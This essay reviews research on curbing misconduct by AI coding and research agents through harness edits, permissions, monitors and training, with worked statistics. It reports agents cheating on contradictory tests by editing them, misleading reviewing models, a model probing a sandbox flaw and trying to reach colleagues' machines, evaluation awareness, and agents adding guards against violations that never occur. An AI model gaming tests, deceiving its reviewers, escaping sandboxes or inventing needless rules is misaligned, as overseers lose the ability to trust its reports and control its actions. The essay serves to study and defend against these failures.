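The best measurements of these effects come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which alters the tests for coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. An agent can pass such a test only by breaking the specification, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. The benchmark has one set of 103 short programming tasks and another of 349 repair tasks in real software repositories. Each set comes in two versions. The first changes a single expected result, and the second, which the figures below use, adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

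| Model and tasks | Change in the harness | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short tasks | Stricter instruction | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short tasks | Stricter instruction | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, repository tasks | Stricter instruction | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, repository tasks | Stricter instruction | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5, repository tasks | Option to stop and flag | 54% | 9% |
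| o3, repository tasks | Option to stop and flag | 49% | 12% |

These models are more than a year old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The comparisons are still useful because the weights stayed the same within each row.

The looser instructions told the agent to implement the specification and not to modify the tests. The strictest also told it to examine the tests critically, stop if they were flawed, and not shape its code to pass them. The strictest instructions almost eliminated cheating by GPT-5 on short tasks, so the model could clearly notice the conflict and respond to it properly. With only 103 tasks, though, the observed rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, an agent that runs thousands of times a day would still cheat a lot.

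On the repository tasks the instruction did much less. GPT-5's cheating rate fell by 12 points, which is too much to be chance if the runs are independent. On the same assumption, Opus 4.1's fall of 5 points could be chance, since it is only about 1.3 standard errors. Some of the remaining cheating may be misunderstanding, because contradictions are harder to spot in a large codebase. In one case Opus 4.1 said its change preserved compatibility with older code, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misread the task.

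The harness also made the strict instruction hard to follow. The agent was supposed to stop when it found a flawed test, but the software required it to complete a fixed number of turns and kept reporting that its submissions had failed. When the researchers let it end the run by submitting a request for human help, cheating by GPT-5 and o3 fell to around 10%. Much of what had looked like a stubborn tendency was a response to having no honest way to stop. The comparison somewhat overstates the option's benefit, because an agent that flags the task early also loses its later chances to cheat. The option also worked much less well for Opus 4.1, so a developer can't assume that it will help every model.

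Restricting access to the tests had more predictable effects. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored most of the legitimate performance. This restriction helped most with Opus 4.1, because Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, only one of which is prevented by making the tests read-only.

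The monitors did worst on the more realistic work. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short tasks, but on repository tasks Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. A monitor tested only on short tasks may therefore miss about half of the cheating on large ones.

In a newer case, Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that designed training methods for other models. The agents' harness contained all three kinds of measure: a briefing stated the rules, file permissions kept the most sensitive test data out of reach, and monitors checked both the code and the trajectories. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewing model. None of the 39 became a reported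 result. The true rate may be higher, since the 2.4% includes only cases that a monitor noticed and another model then confirmed. The agents were never run without the rules, so nobody knows how much cheating the rules prevented.

### Training the tendency down

Those automated researchers' work is also the broadest recent test of training as a remedy. Chen and colleagues gave them ten kinds of misconduct to reduce, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). All ten mitigations used training, because the rules required every method to train the target model and return its new weights. A method could also include other measures, such as changes to how the model selects its words at run time, so the results don't necessarily show the effect of training alone.

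The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks for the failure in question. For each benchmark it computed the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model whose score rises from 0.50 to 0.91 has closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The automated researchers had to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if the score on even one benchmark doesn't improve, so a large gain on one could not make up for no gain on another.

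The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap on Gemma-2-2B. It trained an adapter to keep the model's answer to a neutral question when the same question came with pressure or a false claim. Trained on this alone, the model might learn to contradict whatever the user adds, so the method also used pairs of examples that differed only in whether the added statement was true. The adapter learned to affirm the true statements and correct the false ones.

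The improvements carried over to some new settings. For each of the ten failures, the model trained with the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model generates conversations meant to provoke the misconduct and scores the worst behaviour in each. The trained models did better for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, but the researchers trained those models afresh rather than transferring the correction from the smaller ones.

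They chose each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism in a different setting. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, count as separate mechanisms, and a fix for one may not help with the other. The company in the invented example could not conclude from these results that training against false reports would also keep its agent within its permissions. Relying on a single judge and a single type of failure would also be a problem, because Chen and colleagues found that the result of optimising on just one benchmark did not generalise.

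After the training, scores also fell on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check. They fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each fall was within its confidence interval, but ten falls out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. The rule meant to reject harmful methods could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If training against misconduct makes a model somewhat worse at following instructions, it also makes the instructions in the harness less effective.

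It is also unclear how much of the improvement required training. Chen and colleagues compared the trained models with the untrained ones, but not with untrained models given a well-written instruction. A developer most needs that second comparison before paying for a training run. Chen and colleagues also reproduce a human researcher's proposal, which cites an experiment in which an honesty instruction alone raised honesty under pressure by about 9 to 12 points.

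In a smaller study on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on the Petri audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same score, so this study lacks the independent test that the small models had. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether any of the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a working agent is likely to go through next.

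*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns more generally that automated safety research can look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues reply that they judge outcomes by fixed benchmarks, which leaves less room for human misjudgement. This is a fair answer for the ten failures as the benchmarks define them, but a benchmark only approximates what happens in use.

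Evidence from a deployed model is less controlled. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so it's impossible to tell which of them helped. A drop in flags can also mean that the misconduct became harder to detect, and even if it didn't, about half of the misconduct remained.

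### Two decisions at OpenAI

Two decisions OpenAI made in 2026 show how one developer weighs a remaining tendency toward misconduct. In the first, the company paused access to its model for very long tasks after the model took actions in internal use that no evaluation had predicted. It then wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model further, gave users a better view of long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a run. In July, OpenAI reported that it had restored limited internal access.

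OpenAI first replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but OpenAI gives no figure. It judged everything they missed to be low in severity, including a failed attempt to get into other employees' machines. The model evidently still attempted such actions in the replay, so any training it had received by then had not removed the tendency. OpenAI accepted the remaining misbehavior for a limited group of users, with a monitor running and a person able to intervene.

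The company reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It had changed the training, the monitoring and the users' tools together, so this doesn't establish that the monitor was responsible. The company also might not know about misconduct that the monitor missed.

The opposite decision came in late September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. Rai also summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

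NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in being less inclined to give up when a task became hard. Persistence had also caused much of the trouble with the long-task model, and training an agent not to give up plausibly makes it more likely to overstep. Jain spoke of a trade-off in general terms, but neither article reports an experiment showing one.

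OpenAI could in principle have released GPT-6.1 Astra with tighter permissions and more monitoring, but it chose not to. This fits the earlier system card, which calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring a support for it. The decision doesn't prove that no harness could have contained the model, because the same tendency would do more harm in a public release, with far more users and situations than a limited internal trial, and the company was under scrutiny for earlier incidents. The episode does suggest that trained improvements can be fragile from one model to the next. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and the next version fell short on this.

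### Limits that don't depend on the model

A permission limit can prevent misconduct however strongly an agent is inclined to it, which training can't do. If b equals 1, r is zero whatever the value of p. An agent that never receives the password to the production database can't misuse it, so developers don't have to measure its tendency to do so or guess how that tendency will change with the next model.

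In practice, b may be less than 1, and it can also depend on the model. OpenAI instructed its long-task model to post some results only to Slack, but the model also published them on GitHub. Conflicting instructions were partly to blame, since results for the public benchmark it was working on are supposed to be posted there. Even so, the sandbox should have prevented outside access. Earlier models had given up when it blocked them, but this one kept trying for an hour and found a flaw in it. A barrier may have held for years only because the models it blocked didn't persist. Withholding a password from an agent is safer than restricting an agent that has one, since there is less to get wrong.

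Training has a different weakness. The model may learn to behave well only when it expects a test. Suppose the judge scores only runs that look like tests. A model that behaves well only in those runs earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere, so measured misconduct could fall from 8% to zero while the rate in real use stayed at 8%. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its results for GPT-6 Astra. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased this awareness, which helps to the extent that they can measure it.

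Experiments with instructions have the same problem, since a model may also obey more carefully when it suspects a test. A working permission limit applies whether or not the model suspects a test, but it can only block actions that somebody can define in advance, so it cannot stop a model from writing a false sentence in a review.

The company should therefore not let its review agent approve changes, however well the training seems to have gone. The best way to find out whether training has made the agent's reports more honest is to have a person check a random sample of reviews from ordinary use, because those runs look least like a test. The sample needs to include reviews that the monitor passed, or the company will count only the false reports it already knows how to catch.

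## Writing, testing and reviewing a harness fix

A developer who corrects an agent through its harness has to show that the edit repairs the failure and breaks little else. The usual steps are to collect the failures, propose a small edit, write down its expected effect and the condition for withdrawing it, replay old cases, accept or reject the edit, and record the decision. Agentic Harness Engineering, a system that Lin and colleagues built for a coding agent, automates most of these steps. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that does so, in which the model that runs the agent also proposes the edits.

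### Checking that the failures happened

The judge can flag a run that contains no failure. In the invented example, where a coding agent claims that tests passed without running any, in some of the 80 flagged runs the agent may have run tests that the judge's program did not recognise. An edit made in response to those mistaken flags would fix nothing. It would also tend to stay in the harness, because removing a rule against something that never happens doesn't change any score.

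Language models do propose such edits. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the records of a simple board game and asked them to choose guards from a menu of four. One guard blocked violations of an unspecified "special rule". The game's program could not produce such a violation, and the records marked every move as legal, so the right choice was to leave that guard out. The models never chose it in 60 runs where the moves showed no pattern, but they chose it in 15 of 60 runs where some games happened to visit the same square repeatedly. In those 15, they explained that the repeated moves probably broke a rule.

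Real board games have rules about repetition, and the models seem to have assumed that this one did too. Three patterns that don't match any such rule, like moves along one diagonal, led to no false guards in 180 runs. GLM-5.1 accounts for 11 of the 15 cases, and two of the five models had none, so 25% isn't a rate to expect from other models.

The instructions also contributed, because they described the games to the models as failing. When the researchers asked instead for guards "warranted by these episodes", the count fell to zero in 60 runs. Adding a sentence saying that the list of rules was complete had the same effect. Zero in 60 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, but both changes take almost no effort.

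The company in the example should therefore hand over the 80 runs to be examined, not as failures to fix, with a definition of a test run. With only 80 flags, a person can also check each one against its trajectory before anyone writes an edit.

### Proposing a small edit

Failed runs with the same outcome can need different edits. Two runs may both time out, one because the agent repeated a failing command and the other because it waited for a large download. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe each failed run by what the test program rejected, which agent behaviour was connected with the rejection, and whether that behaviour caused it. They group runs together only if all three match. They give the model the largest and most fixable groups first. It then proposes several different edits, each targeting one group and changing only the part of the harness that needs it.

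The accepted edits are short. For the model MiniMax M2.5 on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, three edits were accepted: an instruction to create the required output file early, a note on the correct format for image references, and a rule that redirects the agent after 50 tool messages if it seems stuck. A reviewer can read all three in a couple of minutes.

Small edits are easier to make when the harness is split into separate components. Lin and colleagues keep each component, such as a tool, a hook or the long-term memory, in its own file and save each edit separately in a version-control system. The editing model can write only to these files, not to the test program, the logs or the model's settings, so it can't raise the score by disabling a test or increasing the reasoning time.

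An edit can have the right content but be in the wrong part of the harness. In one task, the agent had to render an image. It produced a correct one, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up, even though the prompt already advised against destroying verified work. The editing model added a more explicit rule and a guard in the shell tool that intercepts commands that would delete checked output. The agent had failed both attempts before these changes and passed both afterwards. It still tried to delete the image in both passing attempts, and the guard stopped it, so the new written rule had not been enough either.

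The guard accepted an override code so that the agent could make legitimate changes after a check. Two rounds later, the agent used the code to delete a web page it had just put online. The next edit removed the override for such deletions.

### Stating the effect in advance

Before anyone tests an edit, its author should write down what it will change and what result would lead to its withdrawal. Otherwise it is too easy to find some task that improved and credit the edit with it. For the finish check, which holds back the agent's final message until a test log exists, the record might be:

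```
edit:         hold back any final message that has no test log
evidence:     80 runs that claim a passing test and contain none,
              each compared with its trajectory
cause:        nothing in the harness requires a test before the report
should fix:   false claims in tasks where the agent starts the tests
may break:    tasks whose tests cannot start
withdraw if:  more than 0.5% of previously correct runs go wrong
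```

Lin and colleagues require a similar entry for every edit. After the next round of tests, a program checks the tasks named in the entry against the results, and the system reverts edits that did not work. The model predicted only about one in nine breakages, so a developer can't replay only the tasks that the edit's author considers at risk.

It is also hard to tell which edit caused a result when several go in together. The entries for the deletion guard and the written rule that came with it listed the same four tasks. Any improvement on those tasks would confirm both edits, even if only the guard worked.

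Lin and colleagues adopt each edit and test it in the next round. On a benchmark this does no harm, but with a deployed agent it would expose users to the edit before anyone knew whether it worked. Zhang and colleagues test each edit before adopting it, which is the better order for a company with customers.

### Replaying old cases

The replay that needs the least compute runs the new code over stored trajectories without calling the model. For the finish check, this shows which of the 1,000 final messages the check would hold back. Developers can learn within minutes if it would stop an honest report because the log has an unfamiliar format. But a stored trajectory can't show how the agent would react to being stopped, so the developers also have to run the tasks again under the new harness.

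This second replay needs a stricter judge than the one that produced the flags. The original judge looked for claims of success without any test run, and the finish check makes such runs almost impossible. That judge would count all 80 runs as repaired, including any in which the agent ran one trivial test and then repeated its claim. The new judge must check whether the tests that ran support the agent's report.

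Zhang and colleagues replay each proposed edit on two sets of tasks, one that supplied the failures and one whose trajectories they withhold from the model proposing the edits. They accept an edit if it raises the number of passes on at least one set and lowers it on neither. Scores rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. GLM-5 had both the largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, and the smallest, from 52.0% to 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

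The second set isn't a clean test of whether edits generalize, because results on it help decide which edits are kept. For GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, the score on this set rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more pass in 66 attempts. The rule also makes no allowance for chance beyond repeating each task. If an edit has no effect and the two scores vary independently, each score has about an even chance of not falling, so the edit passes a quarter of the time or slightly more. Chance can't explain a gain of 40 points, but some accepted edits may have no effect.

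Useless edits can accumulate. In a second experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues let their models add guards over four rounds but not remove them. Under a rule that accepted any edit that didn't lower the score, 11 of 60 runs had the guard against the impossible violation by the last round. A rule that required a higher score would reject this guard if a model proposed it alone, but accepted it twice when a model proposed it together with guards against real failures.

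The rule that worked best was to accept a guard only if the model cited a game in which a program confirmed that the violation occurred and that the guard removed it. Under this rule, the models never adopted the useless guard and adopted both useful guards in all 60 runs. A developer can apply the same idea to the finish check by citing a run with a false claim and showing that the edit prevents it. The evidence will be less certain than in the board game, because no program can decide with certainty whether a report is honest.

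Removing useless guards later is possible but less safe. When the researchers asked the models to reconsider their guards, the models removed the useless one 88% of the time. But when given a false record of which guards had helped, the models deleted useful guards just as readily.

Zhang and colleagues test edits one at a time, so a useless edit can't be accepted just because it was tested with a useful one. Their published procedure then merges all the accepted edits and adopts the result without applying the rule to the combination. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the combination should be tested too. Their complete harness raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, but on the 30 hardest tasks it scored only 53.3%, while the starting harness with just the new memory scored 63.3%. Part of that difference may be chance, because there were so few tasks. But Lin and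 colleagues plausibly attribute the lower score to several edits that told the agent to check its work again and together used up steps it needed for the task.

### The case for changing only the harness

Akhtyamov, writing about banks that use agents to screen credit applicants, draws on procedures like these to argue that the harness is the only part of an agent that an institution should allow to evolve. A bank's supervisor expects every change to have a version, an owner, a test result and an approval, and an agent that continually rewrites itself leaves none of these to review. Unlike a weight update, a harness edit comes with a named change, a cause and a test.

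He accepts that the agent can't learn anything that instructions and combinations of components can't express, and that engineers have to handle any task beyond the base model. He considers this the right trade-off for regulated lending and does not claim that his system finds better fixes than others.

The argument is weaker against training that happens in separate releases, because a new checkpoint can also have a version number, an owner, a test report and an approval. Reviewers still can't read what changed in the checkpoint, but how much that matters depends on how much they learn from reading a harness edit.

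### A rule for admitting edits

Akhtyamov's gate puts each edit through two tests on old cases. Let n be the number of cases in which the error under repair is possible. Among these, let b be the number that the edit repairs and c the number that it breaks. The improvement g is the average over the n cases, where a repaired case counts as 1, a broken one as −1 and any other as 0. The variance v of that average follows directly:

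g = (b − c)/n

v = (b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³

The first test requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, g − 1.96√v, to be above zero, so that the whole interval indicates an improvement. The second test covers every case that the old harness handled correctly, whatever the type of error, and allows the edit to break at most 0.5% of them.

Suppose the old harness handled 920 of the company's 1,000 runs correctly, and the company replays all of them with the finish check. In 600 of the runs, a separate service runs the tests and always produces a log, so the false claim is possible only in the other 400. The check repairs 30 of the 80 bad runs. In the remaining 50, the agent still claims more than its tests support. The check also breaks 4 good runs among the 400, because their tests could not start and the agent used up its steps trying to satisfy the check.

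g = (30 − 4)/400 = 0.065

v = 34/400² − 26²/400³ ≈ 0.000202

lower bound = 0.065 − 1.96 × 0.0142 ≈ 0.037

The edit passes both tests, the second because 4 of 920 is 0.43%. With 6 broken runs, the lower bound would still be about 0.031, but the edit would fail the second test because 6 of 920 is 0.65%. An edit can break at most 4 of the 920 good runs, however many bad runs it repairs. Even an edit that repaired all 80 bad runs would be rejected if it broke 6 good ones, though most users would probably want it. The rule counts all cases equally, however serious they are, so the company has to consider the actual harm when it chooses the limit.

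Chance variation in the model's output is a bigger problem for this rule. Suppose the agent has an independent 20% chance of making the false claim each time it runs any of the 400 tasks. If the company replayed the *unchanged* harness, about 64 good runs would turn bad (20% of 320) and about 64 bad runs would turn good. The 64 newly bad runs are 7% of the 920, or 14 times the limit. The gate would reject an edit that did nothing, and nearly every useful edit too. If instead the same 80 tasks failed every time, replaying the unchanged harness would turn no good runs bad. The company can find out which case is closer to its own by replaying the old harness before it tests the new one.

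The company can avoid this problem by running each task many times and comparing the error rates. But when the rate is around 8%, it could need up to about 23,000 runs with each harness to measure the difference to within half a percentage point. Akhtyamov proposes scaling the limit to the expected noise, which would take fewer runs, but he has not yet tested this.

### What the gate did in simulation

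Akhtyamov's experiment mostly avoids this difficulty because it contains no language model. A fixed rule stands in for the agent, and the simulation reverses its answer in 2% of cases, the same ones for every version of the harness. A random search through a list of possible edits produces the proposals, and the components needed for the right repair are available from the start. The experiment therefore tests the gate but not whether a model could write good edits.

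The simulated agent screens 23,000 alerts about company owners and either flags or clears each one. Partway through, the regulator reinterprets the rule and the old harness begins to flag too many. Over 90 runs, the search proposed 7,449 edits and the gate admitted 144. None of the 144 increased the errors on old cases that the gate had not seen. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler check, which admitted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent work. It admitted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the agent ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

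The simpler check failed because analysts reviewed every flag but only 5% of the cleared cases, so it missed most of the new errors when an edit made the agent flag fewer owners. For example, the gate rejected an edit that told the agent to stop treating an owner's formal listing as a reason to flag. Among cases that should be cleared, the edit removed 287 false alarms and added 4, so it easily passed the first test. But it also made 864 of 6,696 previously correct answers wrong (12.9%), because the agent now cleared owners it should have flagged.

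These results don't show how much of the benefit came from the rule itself. The gate had correct labels for all of its old cases, while the simpler check used only the errors that analysts had found, so better labels may account for much of the difference. The absence of harmful edits is also weak evidence, as Akhtyamov says. The cases used to look for harm alternated with the gate's cases in the same stream, and the same rule labelled both, so an edit that passed on one half would almost always pass on the other.

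The labels must also match the current standard. When Akhtyamov kept the old labels after the reinterpretation, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposed edits, including 470 that produced exactly the correct harness. The company in the example would have the same problem if it changed its mind about what an honest report must contain. Someone has to write down the new standard and relabel the old runs before the search for a fix begins.

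Even with the right labels, the gate sometimes rejected the right edit. For one type of large change in the rule, only 5 of 10 runs reached the correct harness, and the gate rejected it 24 times. In some cases, the 2% noise had reversed the old harness's wrong answer to the right one. The noise also reversed the corrected harness's right answer, so the gate counted a breakage. With a limit of 1% instead of 0.5%, all ten runs reached the correct harness and the gate still admitted nothing harmful.

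The gate records each decision, including rejections, before an edit takes effect. A later reviewer can use the rejections to judge how much luck may have helped the admitted edit pass.

### Whether reviewers understand what they read

A readable edit helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can see what it does. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) measured how well language models can do this. They took real harness changes from three systems that rewrite their own harnesses and had GPT 5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into those changes. Both edits in a pair sit in the same place and appear to do the same job, but one violates an obligation, such as keeping accurate records or staying within permitted access. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor can't tell the two apart just by recognising the model's style.

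The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, judged 90.4% of the edits correctly when told which lines to look at, compared with about 50% for guessing. It did much worse at explaining what was wrong. It correctly identified which of five parts of the process was affected in 47.6% of cases, and which of seven obligations was violated in 49.5%. Some of these categories are close to each other, so a wrong label doesn't always mean the auditor misread the edit. Still, an auditor that detects only that something is wrong can block the edit but can't reliably tell the developers what to repair.

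The task also became harder when the auditor had to find the faulty lines itself, as a reviewer normally does. Opus 5 then found 84.2% of the faults and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless counterparts. Training a small model for the job did not help much. After training, Qwen 3.5 9B found 83.4% of the faults but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits. The study did not measure how well human reviewers would do.

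Wang, Zhang and Shao then audited the published runs of five systems. Four rewrite their own harnesses, and in the fifth, ScientistOne, agents edit the files and settings they work with. The audit used the cheaper GPT 5.6 Luna, which had found 74.9% of the inserted faults and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless counterparts.

False alarms could produce much of the flagged rates, because one iteration can contain many edits. If an iteration has m harmless edits and Luna flags each independently with probability 6.3%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.937^m. The last column gives the m at which false alarms alone would produce the observed rate.

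| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Harmless edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |

For AFlow and ScientistOne, a few harmless edits per iteration would be enough to explain everything Luna found. This explanation fits ADAS less well. With 29 harmless edits per iteration, Luna should have reported about 1.8 findings each time, but it reported 1.12.

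The false-alarm rate on ordinary edits could also be lower than 6.3%, because the researchers had the harmless edits written to resemble faulty ones. Luna also misses some real faults, which makes tampering look less common than it is. The main paper doesn't report how many of the findings in real runs were correct, so the rates measure how often Luna flagged tampering, not how often it occurred. The definition of tampering doesn't require intent, so a careless bug can count.

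Some flagged edits stayed in the harness for a long time. The final best agents in HyperAgents and DGM still had an average of 5.2 and 3.5 of them, respectively, including some from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100 iterations. A reviewer who reads only the latest edit would miss these, so somebody should also read the whole harness occasionally.

### When to review

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who proposed the frozen-weight ceiling, point out that an audit tied to retraining misses harness rewrites. In Zhang and colleagues' results, GLM-5's score on AppWorld nearly doubled while its weights stayed the same, so an auditor who returned only for a new checkpoint would have had no reason to look. Such an audit would also miss scripts and tools that an agent writes and keeps during its work, which a developer may never see.

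A company can avoid this gap by starting a review whenever the harness changes, whoever or whatever made the change. Running an auditing model is inexpensive. Auditing all 1,801 examples in which the model had to find the faults itself cost about $8 with Luna and about $169 with Opus 5. Human attention is scarcer, so it makes sense to audit only the edits that pass the gate. If a gate admitted 144 harmless edits, as many as Akhtyamov's did, Opus 5 would wrongly flag about 14 of them, which a person could check by hand. It would also miss about one in six faulty edits.

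## Training a correction in and testing whether it holds

Once a harness fix works, developers can collect good runs that use it, fine-tune the model on them, and then test the trained model with the fix removed. If the model still behaves well, the correction is in the weights.

### From good runs to an adapter

Tian and colleagues followed this procedure with their travel-planning agents. They ran the 9B model 12 times on each of the 48 development tasks and kept 98 runs, in addition to the 82 they kept for the 4B model. No run scored above the threshold on 15 tasks for the 4B model and 8 for the 9B model, so the training data contained no good solutions to those tasks, which were presumably the hardest.

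They trained two adapters for each model. One changes only the attention layers, which relate different parts of the input to each other. The other also changes the feed-forward layers, where language models seem to store most of their factual associations. On the development tasks, the attention-only adapter did better for the 4B model, and the one that changes both kinds of layer did better for the 9B model. For both models, they used the adapter from the end of the first pass through the data, because the models memorised the runs during a second pass.

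A run can end with a good result and still contain behavior that the agent shouldn't learn. In the invented coding example, the company would run its agent with the finish check and keep the runs whose final report matches the test log. But in some of these runs, the agent first claimed success and ran the tests only after the check refused the claim. Training on every output in such a run would make the false claim more likely, and without the check, nothing would send the agent back to run the tests. The company should leave these runs out or edit them so that the agent runs the tests instead of making the false claim.

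### Four combinations

Testing the trained model only under the revised harness would not show where the correction is. Tian and colleagues therefore tested the old and new harness with the old and new weights. These are their scores on the 72 held-out tasks, using the better adapter for each model:

| Harness | Weights | What the score measures | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Starting point | 0.164 | 0.323 |
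| Revised | Original | Harness fix alone | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Original | Trained | Training alone | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Revised | Trained | Both together | 0.379 | 0.449 |

With the original harness, the trained adapter alone added about 0.13 for both models, roughly as much as the revised harness had. This combination matters most to anyone who wants to remove the fix.

The last row shows whether the two gains add up. With S for the score, h and h′ for the old and new harness, and θ and θ′ for the old and new weights, the interaction is

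I = S(h′, θ′) − S(h′, θ) − S(h, θ′) + S(h, θ)

I is zero if the gains simply add and negative if they overlap. For the 9B model I is −0.124, about the size of the harness gain itself (0.119), so either change alone produced the full gain and adding the other produced nothing more. For the 4B model I is −0.044. The noise figures from the diagnosis stage imply a standard error of about 0.026 for I, so the 4B gains may overlap somewhat or not at all. Tian and colleagues also measured the second row two nights before the others. Adding the adapter to the revised harness gained the 4B model a further 0.082, not much more than the drift of up to 0.05 between nights.

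The adapters repaired different failures in the two models. On held-out tasks under the original harness, the 4B adapter raised the share of delivered plans from 55% to 78% and cut failures of execution control, such as loops, from 65% of runs to 45%, but content failures rose from 8% to 14%. The 9B adapter cut content failures from 28% to 5% and raised healthy runs from 28% to 53%. The 9B result is the best evidence that training can repair content failures left behind by a harness search.

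There is one exception: under the revised harness, the wider 9B adapter also cut content failures on held-out tasks from 19% to 6%, but the average score didn't change. Most of the runs that stopped counting as content failures contained largely unsupported claims instead, so a developer who tracked only content failures would have mistaken the result for a success.

To test whether the content of the runs mattered, Tian and colleagues trained a control adapter for the 9B model on the same inputs, but with the model's outputs shuffled among them. It scored 0.152 on held-out tasks, against 0.379 for the untrained model measured the same night, and its runs took 52 to 65 turns instead of 19. So training on text in this format isn't enough to produce the gain. But shuffled outputs teach a model to give replies unrelated to its input, which would damage almost any model, so the control doesn't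 show that the revised harness was needed to produce the training runs. Training an adapter on the best runs under the original harness would test that.

The size of the gain also depends on the training recipe. With a larger set of about 200 runs per model, the 4B model's attention-only adapter gained only 0.062 on held-out tasks, half as much as before, while the wider adapter gained 0.117. Changing all the weights gained about 0.04 more than the wider adapter for both models, but the correction can then no longer be detached. One disappointing training attempt is therefore weak evidence that a correction can't be trained into the weights, just as one stalled search is weak evidence against a harness fix.

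### Gains that did not train in

The same procedure failed on WebArena-Lite, where the revised harness had raised the 9B model's score on unseen tasks from 0.256 to 0.344. Tian and colleagues used 157 fully correct runs to train an adapter and, separately, all the model's weights. The model with the adapter scored 0.216 under the original harness and 0.327 under the revised one, and the fully trained model scored 0.231 and 0.331. All four scores are within noise (0.064 on this benchmark) of the untrained model's score under the same harness.

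Tian and colleagues attribute this gain to what the model was shown. One edit made the harness keep the two most recent web pages in the model's input instead of one, and it accounts for about 0.12 of the improvement on the development tasks. If the harness drops a page, no change to the weights can restore it. They infer that developers can train in the edits that change what the model writes, but should keep the edits that change what it sees in the harness.

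This rule is useful because a developer can apply it before any training, by reading the accepted edits. But training might teach an agent to write down the important facts before a page disappears, which would recover some of the benefit without the second page. The rule also doesn't explain why training added nothing under the revised harness, where the model saw both pages. There the trained models delivered more answers (81% and 88%, up from 77%), but the accuracy of those answers fell from 0.44 to 0.39 and 0.37.

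Gemma 4 12B shows that failure labels alone are not enough to decide whether to train a model. Content failures were its largest class, but training had no clear effect. Under the original harness, an adapter raised the score on held-out tasks by 0.018 and full training lowered it by 0.003, both within noise. The revised harness had barely improved this model, so the model's runs under that harness may have contained little worth imitating.

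### Choosing what the model imitates

Some harness fixes give the agent a new tool, and a model trained to imitate runs with that tool will keep calling it after the tool is gone. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by correcting each run while it happens. The student model, Qwen3.5-9B, runs in a minimal harness whose only tool is the command line. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks each of the student's outputs against guidance drawn from an improved harness before the output takes effect. It either passes the output or replaces it with the smallest correction that the student could have written itself. For instance, if the student tries to finish too early, the reviewer can substitute code that checks the work.

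Only the accepted output enters the record, so the student later trains on runs in which it checked its work without prompting. This would also solve the problem with the coding agent's refused claims, because no false claim would remain in the data.

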